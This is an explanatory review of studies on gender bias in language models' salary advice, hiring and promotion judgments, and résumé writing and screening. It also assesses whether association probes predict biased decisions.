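Sorokovikova and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus their Denver question. They covered five fields at two levels of seniority and collected 30 answers for each version of the user. They report various cases in which the models suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men.

They found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, or 28 percent, when chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women, so the overall figure is not specifically about gender. The others compared ethnic groups, or expatriates, migrants and refugees. They also combined traits, and a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This shows how far the effects of the traits can add up, but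 not how much of the difference comes from gender.

In another task, a user answered a multiple-choice question and asked the same models whether the answer was right. Wherever the results differed significantly by sex, the models replied "yes" more often to women, even when the women's answers were wrong. So the lower salary figures don't seem to come from a general tendency to rate women as less able.

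Sorokovikova and colleagues also point out that gender can affect the advice even if the user doesn't mention it when asking, because the assistant may have stored it from earlier conversations.

The direction of the gap is less consistent in India. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on questions from technology workers in English and in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The workers asked what starting salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make and what to charge as a freelancer. Each prompt stated one trait, and the options for gender were male, female, non-binary, trans man and trans woman.

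On average across all the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave lower figures to women and non-binary people and higher figures to men and transgender people. Kimi K2.5 instead favoured non-binary people and gave men lower figures.

The models' answers could also differ widely when only the gender identity in a profile changed. In English, the average difference ranged from 9 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 41 percent for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. This measure ignores which gender gets the higher figure. If a model suggests 1 million rupees to a woman and 1.1 million to a man for one profile, and does the opposite for the next, its average difference is nearly 10 percent, although it favors neither gender overall. Some of the difference may therefore be instability that any small change in the prompt would cause.

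The wording of the question affected which gender did best. For each task, Nair and colleagues ranked the five gender identities under each wording, then compared the two wordings whose rankings agreed least. In English, the correlation between those two rankings averaged 0.14 across the models, lower than for any of the other five traits tested. Small changes can reorder a ranking of five items, and some models were more consistent, with Claude Opus 4.7 reaching 0.76 in Hinglish. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any study that asks for a salary in only one way.

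GPT-5.4-mini was tested in both this study and Born and colleagues' American experiment. The American experiment collected thousands of answers per gender, which averages out much of the instability, while Nair and colleagues collected one answer per prompt with the models' randomness set to zero. The studies also differ in country and gender cues, so it is unclear whether the consistent American pattern would appear in India with more data.

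### What models would have an employer offer

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of salary offers in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*. They told GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary for a candidate with one of 320 first names that strongly signalled gender and race. One version of the prompt gave only the name and occupation. Another included a real biography from which the researchers had removed names and gendered pronouns.

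When given biographies, the models offered women lower salaries than men in every occupation with a significant gap except DJ, model and rapper. The gaps were small, at most 1.8 percent. Where significant, they averaged 0.7 percent for GPT-3.5 and 1.2 percent for Llama 3.

These results don't settle whether the gap shrinks when the model is given more information about the candidate. Llama 3's significant gaps averaged 3.75 percent without biographies, more than three times the average with them, but the two averages cover different sets of occupations. Across a fixed set of 16 occupations with US pay data, the average gap was larger with biographies (1.01 percent) than without (0.42 percent).

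Race affected the offers as well. GPT-3.5 offered Black men more than White men in 16 of 28 occupations. It offered White women less than White men in 19 and never offered them more.

When Nghiem and colleagues asked the same models to choose whom to hire from a list of eight names, with one man and one woman from each of four racial groups, the preference was reversed. GPT-3.5 chose mostly women in 23 of 30 occupations and Llama 3 in 22, although women held most of the jobs in only 15 of the 30.

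Gerszberg and colleagues examined this contrast more directly by asking the same models three questions about the same résumés: how qualified the candidate was on a scale of 1 to 10, whether the model would hire the candidate, and what total annual compensation it would offer. They asked each question in a separate conversation.

Women generally received higher ratings than men and were more likely to be hired, but five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered them less money. Each model answered each question without access to the others, so it can't have lowered a woman's pay to make up for hiring her.

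Salaries are harder to average than yes-or-no decisions because one chief executive's pay can outweigh that of many junior staff. Gerszberg and colleagues therefore rescaled each offer against the other offers for the same résumé, then compared the shares of men and women who were offered more than the average. In dollars, the largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men when prompted to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

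All of these models date from early 2024 or before, and nobody has repeated the three-question test on 2026 models. The contrast between Gao and colleagues' hiring results and Born and colleagues' pay results suggests that the split may persist in newer models.

Nghiem and colleagues suspect that post-training, the usual explanation for models' preference for women in hiring, also explains why a model would prefer a woman but recommend a lower salary for her. Developers may have trained their models to avoid the familiar kind of discrimination, in which an employer rejects a woman, and focused less on salary figures. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

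*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found little or no gender pay gap in the salaries language models generated. Four models invented workers for 41 occupations, including each worker's salary. In the 25 occupations with adequate US data, men's actual earnings were higher than women's by a median of $7,592. The median gap was zero in three of the models and $750 in the fourth, Gemini. The paper concludes that the models base salary mostly on the job.

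This result conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. Nghiem and colleagues also found almost identical medians for men and women, so they compared means instead. Inventing a typical worker is also a different task from advising someone or setting their pay. Still, the result is useful evidence that a model can estimate what a job pays without varying the estimate by gender.

### Do average preferences or market pay justify different advice?

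Born and colleagues consider an objection to their own interpretation. Women may, on average, value flexible work more than men do, and men may care more about pay. A model that knows only Maria's gender would then give her better advice, on average, by ranking remote work near the top. People want personalised advice, and a good human adviser also makes guesses about a client.

They reply that the prompts included no preference or family circumstances, such as children. The candidates had the same qualifications and jobs. To give them different advice, a model has to apply a group average to a person who has said nothing about her own wishes. Born and colleagues call this statistical discrimination, even if the averages are correct.

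Participants rated how closely each term fits the role of breadwinner or caregiver, not how much men and women want it. Advice based on stereotypes and advice based on accurate averages could therefore both produce a correlation of −0.71. To tell them apart, researchers would need to survey male and female managers about what they want to negotiate.

Preferences can also depend on what people know. Born and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Amen Jalal in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms converged once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. If preferences do shift this way, a model that prioritizes flexible hours for women without mentioning the cost may reinforce a preference that better information would change.

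A chatbot can resolve this dispute in practice by asking candidates what matters most to them in the job. Their answer is far more informative than a first name. The case for guessing is strongest when asking is difficult or impossible, but in a conversation it takes only one question. Born and colleagues did not test whether the gap disappears when the candidate states a preference. If a man and a woman both said that equity mattered most and still got different rankings, average differences in preferences between men and women could not justify the gap.

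A weaker argument for suggesting lower salaries to women is that lower figures are more realistic because women earn less. The overall US pay gap doesn't hold the job and the profile constant, as these experiments do. The models also don't reproduce the market. In the occupations that Nghiem and colleagues could compare with official data, the real pay gap between men and women averaged 13 percent, against about 1 percent or less in the models' offers. An opening request is also a starting point for bargaining rather than a forecast of earnings. The employer will probably bargain down from it, so a woman who starts lower because other women earn less is likely to end up with less too.

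A defender of suggesting lower salaries to women could argue that careful advice should allow for employers who react badly when a woman asks for a lot. That would justify explaining the risk and letting her decide, but not giving her a lower number without explanation, which takes that choice away from her.

### Promotion decisions and performance reviews

Few studies have directly tested promotion decisions or performance reviews. The tests that used sentence templates about promotion measured which pronoun a model predicted, not whom it would select for promotion.

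The closest thing to a promotion audit is one scenario in Rozado's study for the Manhattan Institute, in which models read two managers' evaluations of two employees and chose which employee to promote. Twenty models each judged 50 pairs of evaluations twice, with the genders swapped the second time, making about 2,000 decisions in total. The preference for women was statistically significant in ten of the study's twelve desirable scenarios, including promotion, and the two exceptions were both medical scenarios.

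In three undesirable scenarios that also concerned employees, the models chose whom to lay off, whom to relocate, and which of two people was more accountable for a failed project, based on their performance reviews. None showed a significant gender difference. Each scenario had about 2,000 decisions, so the study could have missed a deviation of two or three percentage points from an even split.

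These results have the weaknesses of any forced choice, and ten of the same models wrote all the evaluations. The format is more realistic for promotion than for a first screen, because a manager filling one senior post has to choose. But many employers promote everyone who meets a standard, and Rozado's test provides little evidence of how a model would judge each employee alone.

Nair and colleagues tested the related decision of annual raises. Their 27 profiles combined two, five or eight years' experience with strong, average or weak achievements at one of three employers, including Google India. The employee then asked what percentage raise to expect. For most models, raises showed larger differences between otherwise identical people than any other task, counting all six traits together. This partly reflects the scale, because a raise of 10 percent instead of 8 counts as a 22 percent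 difference but changes the employee's salary by less than 2 percent. The study also measured what the employee should expect rather than what a manager would grant.

*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models how far they agreed with statements that men or women make better managers, and all ten leaned towards women. The effects were small, from 0.16 standard deviations for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.33 for GPT-5.2. Much of the lean came from the models rejecting claims that men are better, which they did more strongly than they endorsed claims that women are. Agreement with general statements about managers does not show how a model would judge two employees' records.

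The evidence on how models rate performance is better, but it leaves out gender. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies on a five-point scale. On an ordinary scale, the model gave about 60 percent of them the middle rating. When told to give the lowest rating to the worst 20 percent, it gave that rating to only 0.2 percent. Its ratings varied more when it judged several executives together. In another experiment, the model had objective but imperfect data on workers' output and rated the workers more accurately than human raters did.

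If nearly everyone gets a 3 or a 4, a gender audit may miss a small difference in how the model assesses men and women, because the difference doesn't change the rating. A yes-or-no screen also hides small differences when candidates are far from the cut-off. A good audit would therefore include employees close to the line between two ratings, and would compare cases with hard performance data to cases where the model has only a manager's impressions.

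Written reviews are harder to score, because a model can be equally positive about two people but praise them for different things. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of model-written evaluations of university teachers, noted that little research existed on such texts. It drew on research on reviews written by people, which found that women received more remarks that raise doubts, such as unnecessary references to the stability of their personal lives, and less specific feedback on how to improve. A researcher could count both features in reviews that a model writes from identical notes about a man and a woman.

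Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* is an informal version of that test. Textio, a company that has analysed workplace feedback, asked ChatGPT to review, for example, an engineer who collaborates well with "his" or "her" teammates. In the company's own data on more than 25,000 employees, human reviewers more often called men ambitious and confident, and women collaborative and helpful. Textio reports the same tendencies in ChatGPT's reviews. The test used only a handful of prompts on an early version of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about current models. It does show why the overall tone of a review is a poor measure of gender bias, since "helpful" and "ambitious" are both compliments, but a panel choosing a director may give more weight to the second.

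## Experiments on résumés that models write and then score

In a name-swap audit, the man and the woman submit the same résumé. If they each have a chatbot write one instead, the two résumés may differ before the employer's software reads them. The wording can introduce a gender association that remains even if someone deletes the name and pronouns.

### Different words for men and women

Early evidence came from reference letters. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), a registered plan for experiments on CVs, cites 2023 work by Wan and colleagues as evidence that language models can write heavily biased letters. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) reported experimental evidence of gender bias in recommendation letters that ChatGPT wrote. These results may not carry over to résumés. A letter is mostly opinion about someone's character, which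 leaves a model plenty of room for stereotypes, while a résumé consists mostly of employers, dates and duties.

In a small experiment that more closely resembled job applications, researchers gave GPT-5 invented profiles of 24 Italian graduates under 35, balanced by gender, and asked it to suggest jobs. The suggested job titles did not differ significantly between men and women, but the adjectives did. GPT-5 tended to describe women as emotional and empathetic, and men as strategic and analytical.

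With only 12 people of each gender, the experiment could detect only very large differences in the jobs the model suggested. If the model had suggested a management job to two of the women, the difference would have been significant at the 5 percent level only if it had suggested one to at least eight of the men. The similar job titles are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 gives men and women the same career advice.

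In a related experiment, researchers gave a model 114 LinkedIn job advertisements and had it portray the ideal candidate for each. The model made 71 percent of the candidates men, but all the candidates for human resources jobs were women. In the story-writing tests, by contrast, recent models produced far more women than men.

The gender cue can also come from the user's own writing. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. A woman who asks for help with a cover letter might therefore get a plainer draft even if she hasn't stated her gender.

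### Recovering gender from a résumé without a name

*Automating Inequality?* covers both the writing and the screening of résumés by language models. Kenza Elass, Germain Gauthier, Debora Nozza and Paola Profeta of Bocconi University published it in PNAS in November 2026. Antipov's detailed Russian account of the study, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), lists the six models as Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation.

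The researchers randomly assigned a gender in the prompt and kept the other conditions the same. Their 2024 plan also included a version in which the model was not given the applicant's gender. That version is useful because comparing only men with women can't show whether a model changes its writing for women, for men or for both.

When writing for women, the models more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. Antipov notes that these rarely help anyone get promoted.

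The Bocconi team then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to predict from the remaining text whether a model had written each résumé for a man or a woman. The classifier was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

A classifier can infer an applicant's gender from several words that are each only weakly associated with it. Suppose that each of several words, such as "supportive", appears in 30 percent of women's résumés and 20 percent of men's. Each word that appears in a résumé multiplies the odds that it is a woman's by 1.5. If a résumé contains four such words and they occur independently, then starting from even odds, the odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and a classifier that guesses "woman" will be right 84 percent of the time. If an employer deletes the most obviously feminine word, the classifier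 can still use the other three.

Random assignment makes the 81 percent figure more informative than it would be for real résumés. A classifier could identify many real applicants' gender from occupation alone, by guessing that nurses are women and plumbers are men. In the Bocconi experiment, the models wrote résumés for men and women in the same occupations, so the classifier had to rely on how the models described them.

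The figure doesn't show how often an employer could identify a real applicant's gender, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out. It also doesn't show that the wording affects anyone's chances, because a screening model might ignore the words the classifier used.

Résumés that people write can also reveal gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites studies suggesting that employers infer gender from other signals when a résumé has no name. One study it cites found that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. Removing feminine wording from a woman's application could therefore hurt her chances, at least with human employers who can still tell she is a woman.

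### Separating the wording from the gender label

If women's résumés get lower scores, the cause could be the text, the stated gender or both. To separate these causes, a researcher can take résumés that a model wrote for men and for women, and have a model score each one twice, labeled once as a man's and once as a woman's. The table gives invented average scores out of 100.

| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
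| --- | --- | --- |
| Résumé written for a man | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 79.2 | 78.0 |

A résumé written for a man and labeled as a man's scores 80, while one written for a woman and labeled as a woman's scores 78, a total gap of 2 points. Changing only the label from man to woman lowers the score by 1.0 or 1.2 points, depending on the text, for an average of 1.1. Changing only the text lowers it by 0.8 or 1.0 points, depending on the label, for an average of 0.9. The two averages add up to the total gap.

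A name-swap audit would measure only the effect of the label, which is about half the gap in this example. Hiding the applicant's gender from the screening model would remove that half and leave the effect of the wording.

According to Antipov, the Bocconi team found that the models could score the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender from female to male, and that the wording the models had chosen also affected the scores. A woman could therefore lose out both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model assessed it.

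*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), a December seminar abstract from an earlier version of the project, reported that leading models discriminated against women and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. In the 2026 paper, the average gap in screening scores was close to zero. Newer models are the most likely reason for the change, since GPT 5.4 and several of the others did not exist in 2024, but the experiments may also have changed in other ways.

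### An average near zero, with opposite gaps underneath

The average gap is near zero because gaps in opposite directions offset each other. Women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they are no more than 10 percent of workers, and higher by a similar amount where they hold more than 80 percent of the jobs. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), describes the models as a mirror of the labour market because they penalise whichever gender is already in the minority.

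An audit that compares only overall pass rates could miss a model's bias against the minority gender in each occupation. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and 100 men and 900 women apply for nursing jobs. If the model passes 30 percent of the majority gender in each occupation and 25 percent of the minority, the overall pass rate is 29.5 percent for both men and women.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Callback gap (points) |
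| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | 270 of 900 | 25 of 100 | +5 |
| Nursing | 25 of 100 | 270 of 900 | −5 |
| Both | 295 of 1,000 | 295 of 1,000 | 0 |

The model makes engineering and nursing more segregated, even though men and women have the same overall chance of passing. It passes women applying to be engineers and men applying to be nurses less often than the other applicants for those jobs. Women are 10 percent of the applicants for engineering jobs but 8.5 percent of those who pass. If a second screen treated them the same way, their share would fall to about 7 percent.

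Among real applicants, combining data across jobs can hide disparities, although the evidence concerns race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's screening algorithms. Earlier research that combined a vendor's data had found little adverse impact. The paper examined each position separately and found that about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

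Carrasco Farré also suggests that opposite gaps in different occupations explain why earlier studies of gender contradicted each other, and they probably do in part. If women do better as their share of an occupation rises, a test that uses mostly nurses will find a preference for women that may not appear in a test that uses mostly mechanics. This fits the audits by Cruz and colleagues and by Rozado, where the preference for women tended to be stronger in occupations with more women.

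But those two audits also found women ahead in most of the occupations they tested, including some with more men than women. An and colleagues likewise found that models favoured women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. Differences in the mix of occupations can't easily explain this. The audits largely agree that women do better in occupations with more women, but they disagree about the share of women at which the advantage switches from one gender to the other. The models, the gender cues and the question format could all affect that point.

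One remedy, which Carrasco Farré recommends, is to audit each occupation separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations in one occupation, an auditor would need about 1,570 résumés from men and 1,570 from women. The Bocconi experiment had an average of only 360 résumés per occupation across all six models, so its results for groups of similar occupations are more reliable than a result for any single occupation would be. Scoring the same résumé under both labels requires fewer documents, but it measures only the effect of the label.

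### How a small difference in scores changes a shortlist

Screening software accepts or rejects applications based on their scores, so the effect of a 2.7 percent difference in score depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. The difference would be minor if the employer read every application.

Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the women's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower. The two curves overlap almost completely, and a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man 47 percent of the time. If the employer sets the cutoff so that 10 percent of men pass, it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the men's average and 1.38 above the women's, so only about 8.4 percent of women pass. The table repeats the calculation for a lenient cutoff and a very strict one.

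| Men who pass | Women who pass | Callback gap (points) | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 46.0% | +4.0 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | +1.6 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | +0.24 | 0.76 |

As the cutoff gets stricter, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the impact ratio falls. The tool would comfortably meet the four-fifths guideline with a lenient cutoff and fail it with a very strict one, even though the model scores applicants the same way in both cases.

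The Bocconi team simulated this step with its own scores. In occupations where women are less than 10 percent of workers, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen. This gap would give an impact ratio of 0.90 if 50 percent of men passed, or 0.76 if 20 percent did.

The experiments did not follow any real applications, so the simulation does not show that employers reject women at this rate. The experiments were also in English and used the US labour market as a reference. Carrasco Farré is concerned that software may apply the same small preference to thousands or even millions of applications.

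### Salary suggestions for the same applicants

When the Bocconi team stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries averaging 1.6 percent less for women than for men with comparable records. The opposite gaps in screening scores did not appear in these pay recommendations. On a monthly salary of $5,000, the pay difference is about $79, or nearly $950 a year. It could reach about $186 a month, or 3.7 percent, in occupations where the real gender pay gap is especially large.

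These differences are far smaller than the actual pay gap in the United States, but they follow its pattern. They also match the contrast in other studies between models' hiring recommendations and their pay recommendations.

The results were less uniform when the researchers replaced the explicit statement with a man's or a woman's name. In occupations with a large pay gap, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women, while GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher ones. Born and colleagues also used names and found that the smaller GPT-5.4-mini recommended higher target salaries to men. Results for one version of a model may therefore not apply to related versions, although the two studies also asked for salaries in different ways.

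Antipov notes that an applicant may treat the suggested salary as an objective estimate of what the job is worth. If the same chatbot also wrote her résumé, the lower figure may seem to her to follow from the résumé.

### Why instructions to be neutral or to favour women failed

Asking the models to be gender-neutral barely changed the results. Carrasco Farré reports that telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations. The models did this whatever the occupation. He says many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

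If a milder instruction had raised women's scores by exactly 2.7 percent in every occupation, women would have drawn level with men in the most male-dominated occupations, but their advantage in the most female-dominated ones would have doubled to about 5.4 percent. No uniform boost can close both gaps, because one favors men and the other favors women. A correction has to work differently in each occupation or make the model stop using gender altogether.

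An employer that uses the pro-women instruction could also face a charge of disparate treatment, since it would be telling the model to judge people by their sex.

Adding details about the applicant's education and experience to the prompt worked better. It made the résumés for men and women more alike, but the models were still biased when they scored them. One would expect this if a model uses stereotypes to fill gaps when it writes but responds directly to the gender label when it scores. For applicants, Bot Mutiny concludes that concrete details leave the writing tool less room to invent a generic profile.

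### Women with less experience on paper

When writing a résumé, a model may invent the applicant's age and work experience. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested the association between gender and age. They chose age partly because it can be checked against objective data. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, so a model that assumes women are younger is wrong. This makes the result easier to interpret than an association that matches labour statistics.

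The researchers first analysed the kind of material that models learn from. In 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories, according to Walsh, writing for the University of California. Words related to youth were also more closely associated with women in text from sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Google News. The difference was greatest for high-status, well-paid occupations such as chief executive and surgeon.

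The researchers then studied ChatGPT using nearly 40,000 résumés. Quinn reports in *Are Hiring Algorithms Favouring Older Men Over Women?* that the model treated women as younger and less qualified than men, and rated older men more highly than women for the same positions. The result was the same whether the researchers supplied the names or ChatGPT invented the applicants.

Differences in experience are harder to remove from résumés than gendered adjectives. Suppose a model writes sample résumés for a male and a female accounts manager, and gives the man nine years' experience and the woman seven. If an employer deletes the names and words like "supportive", the man's résumé still shows more experience. A screening model that prefers his résumé is applying a criterion employers are entitled to use. An audit of the screening step alone would find nothing wrong, because the first model introduced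 the error when it made up the experience.

For the same reason, the higher ratings for older men may combine a preference for men with a preference for age and experience. Comparing a man and a woman of the same age with the same work history would separate the two preferences.

Invented dates also matter less for a real applicant than for a fictitious one. Maria knows how long she has worked in accounts and would presumably correct an error in her résumé. The risk is greater when a user gives the model little information and trusts the result, or when an employer has a model describe a typical successful candidate and compares real applicants with that description. Wording choices, such as whether the same job is described as "assisting with" or "managing" the accounts, are easier to overlook than a wrong date.

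### When a model prefers its own writing

A screening model may also respond to who wrote the résumé. Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models tend to prefer résumés they generated themselves. Because this preference is not directly related to gender, it should raise men's and women's scores equally in an experiment where models write every résumé, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

A screening model's preference for its own writing could create a gender gap in a real applicant pool if men and women used that model to write their résumés at different rates. Suppose the model passes 14 percent of the résumés it wrote and 10 percent of equally good ones that people wrote. If 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women had used it, 12.4 percent of men and 12.0 percent of women would pass, an impact ratio of 0.97. Even a large preference would therefore produce only a small gender gap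 unless men and women differed greatly in which tools they used.

Maria could avoid stereotyped wording, such as a draft that dwells on how helpful she is, by writing her own résumé. But if the employer's model prefers text that it generated, this self-preference may lower her score for a reason unrelated to gender. She could instead have the model write a draft from a full list of her jobs, duties and results, then edit the descriptions herself, although heavy editing might also remove whatever the screening model prefers about its own writing.

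## Studies that compare association scores with decisions

Sentence probes are much easier to run than audits with thousands of applications. An employer could use a probe to choose between models if the models that scored as more stereotyped also made more unequal decisions about men and women. Most researchers who have checked found only a weak relationship or none, but one prominent study found a clear one. The two tasks in that study were unusually alike, which probably explains much of the difference.

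### How the comparison works

Researchers run both tests on the same models and correlate the scores. Many use Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. For example, a probe ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from least to most stereotyped, and a hiring audit ranks the same models 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Four models differ by one place (d = 1) and the last by none, so for n = 5 models:

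ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

As with Kendall's tau, 1 means identical orders and 0 unrelated ones, while −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

Researchers can also test whether a single model's decisions are most unequal on the prompts or occupations where its associations are strongest. This correlation can exist without a correlation across models, and the reverse is also true. It shows an employer which of the model's decisions to check first, while a correlation across models helps the employer choose a model.

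### From word embeddings to language models

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made the comparison that most later studies cite. They scored word embeddings with the association test introduced by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. They then used those embeddings to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech, and measured whether the systems made more errors for one group than for another. The experiments covered hundreds of trained models and settings in English and Spanish.

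The association score and the bias in the finished system rose together only in very restricted settings. In many cases they were unrelated or negatively correlated. Where the correlation was negative, an engineer who picked the embeddings with the lowest association score would tend to get a more biased system. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to measure bias in the application instead of relying on the association test.

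Part of the problem was that the two measurements used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks themselves. The correlation for pronouns, measured on WinoBias, became moderate to high, but for hate speech there was still little or none. Even on WinoBias, embeddings that scored zero on the association test still produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

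Earlier researchers had found a strong correlation between language models' association scores and their task bias when they measured both on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured the associations on WinoBias instead and found that the association score accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation in task bias (r² = 0.025).

The choice of association test matters too. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared scores from several tests with the bias measured on BiasInBios, a collection of short professional biographies that is closer to hiring than most benchmarks. Scores from one variant of the word-embedding test correlated strongly with bias on the biographies, while scores from CrowS-Pairs, which uses stereotypical and less stereotypical sentences, correlated less strongly. The comparison covered only five models, so chance could have changed the order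 of the tests.

Association tests often disagree with each other as well, as Winogender and StereoSet did on reward models. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *Textual entailment is not a better bias metric than token probability* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compared scores based on word probabilities with scores based on whether a model classifies one sentence as implying another. Across seven families of models, the two kinds of score were only very weakly correlated. This limits how well both can predict the same hiring decisions. If two tests are completely uncorrelated, they can't both have a correlation above about 0.71 with those decisions, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1.

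### Occupation tests against stories, personas and exercises

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a standard occupation probe predicts what a model writes when given an ordinary task. They call the standard probes "trick tests" and their alternative RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

The standard test gives the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and adds up the probabilities of 11 male words and 11 female words as the next word. The researchers used 40 occupations from WinoBias, half with mostly male and half with mostly female workers. Against this they set three writing tasks:

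- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation
- a short persona, the kind of fictional user profile that product designers work with, for someone in the occupation
- a very short paragraph about someone in the occupation for a person learning English

The researchers generated 30 texts per occupation for each task, or 64 with Google's Flan-PaLM models, and classified each text as male or female by its pronouns. They then calculated the same three scores for the standard test and for each writing task. *Neutrality* is the average distance from an even split between men and women, in either direction. *Skew* is the average lean towards men. *Stereotype* is the average lean towards whichever gender holds most of the jobs in an occupation.

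A simple case shows why all three scores are needed. Suppose one model makes 80 percent of engineers and 20 percent of nurses male, and another makes 80 percent of each group male. Both have a neutrality score of 0.6, because each occupation is split 80 to 20. The first has a stereotype score of 0.6 and a skew of 0, while the second has a stereotype score of 0 and a skew of 0.6.

The researchers ran both kinds of test on seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. They ran only the writing tasks on GPT-4 and Mixtral, because the providers did not give them access to next-word probabilities. The table shows the rank correlation between the standard test and each writing task.

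| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average of the nine correlations is 0.12, and none of the three scores correlated positively with the standard test in every task. A developer who used the standard test to choose the least biased of the three Llama 2 models would have been right in three of nine comparisons, the number expected from guessing. Choosing among all seven models, the developer would have been wrong all nine times, which would also happen about a quarter of the time with random picks.

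With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the 0.57 in the table could be due to chance. The study could also easily have missed a moderate relationship, because if the true correlation were 0.5, samples of seven models would commonly give anything from −0.4 to 0.9. The results are good evidence that the standard test is a poor way to choose between these models, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of bias are unrelated.

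Lum and colleagues found no relationship across individual occupations for the Llama 2 models. They also tried ten wordings of the standard test and ten of each writing task, and the correlations stayed low. Scores varied significantly more between wordings of the standard test than between wordings of a writing task.

That instability may explain some of the low correlations, because a noisy score can't predict anything well. If half of the variation between models' probe scores came from the wording, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.42 (0.6 × √0.5). This suggests that averaging over many wordings would test probes more fairly, but it doesn't help an employer who has only the noisy score.

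Scores on the writing tasks barely predicted each other either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. So the short probe is not the only measure that predicts poorly. How much a model stereotypes in one kind of text tells us little about how much it does so in another, even when both concern the same 40 occupations.

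None of these tasks involves choosing or rating a person. Lum and colleagues say they did not validate their tasks for realism, and that a teacher or designer should test their own intended use. The study is most relevant to models that write résumés, job advertisements or reviews, and evidence about decisions on applicants has to come from other sources.

### Strong associations and nearly equal decisions

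*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares association scores with decisions in eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 5. It studies social class in Chile, where some surnames are typical of the elite. It doesn't test gender, but its design would work equally well for that.

To measure associations, Abdullah X asked the models to divide 100 points among universities or schools of different status for a given surname. All eight models gave high-status institutions more points for ten elite surnames than for ten rare ones, so the models were not just reacting to unusual names. The difference between the elite surnames and ten common ones ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, which was not statistically significant, to 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

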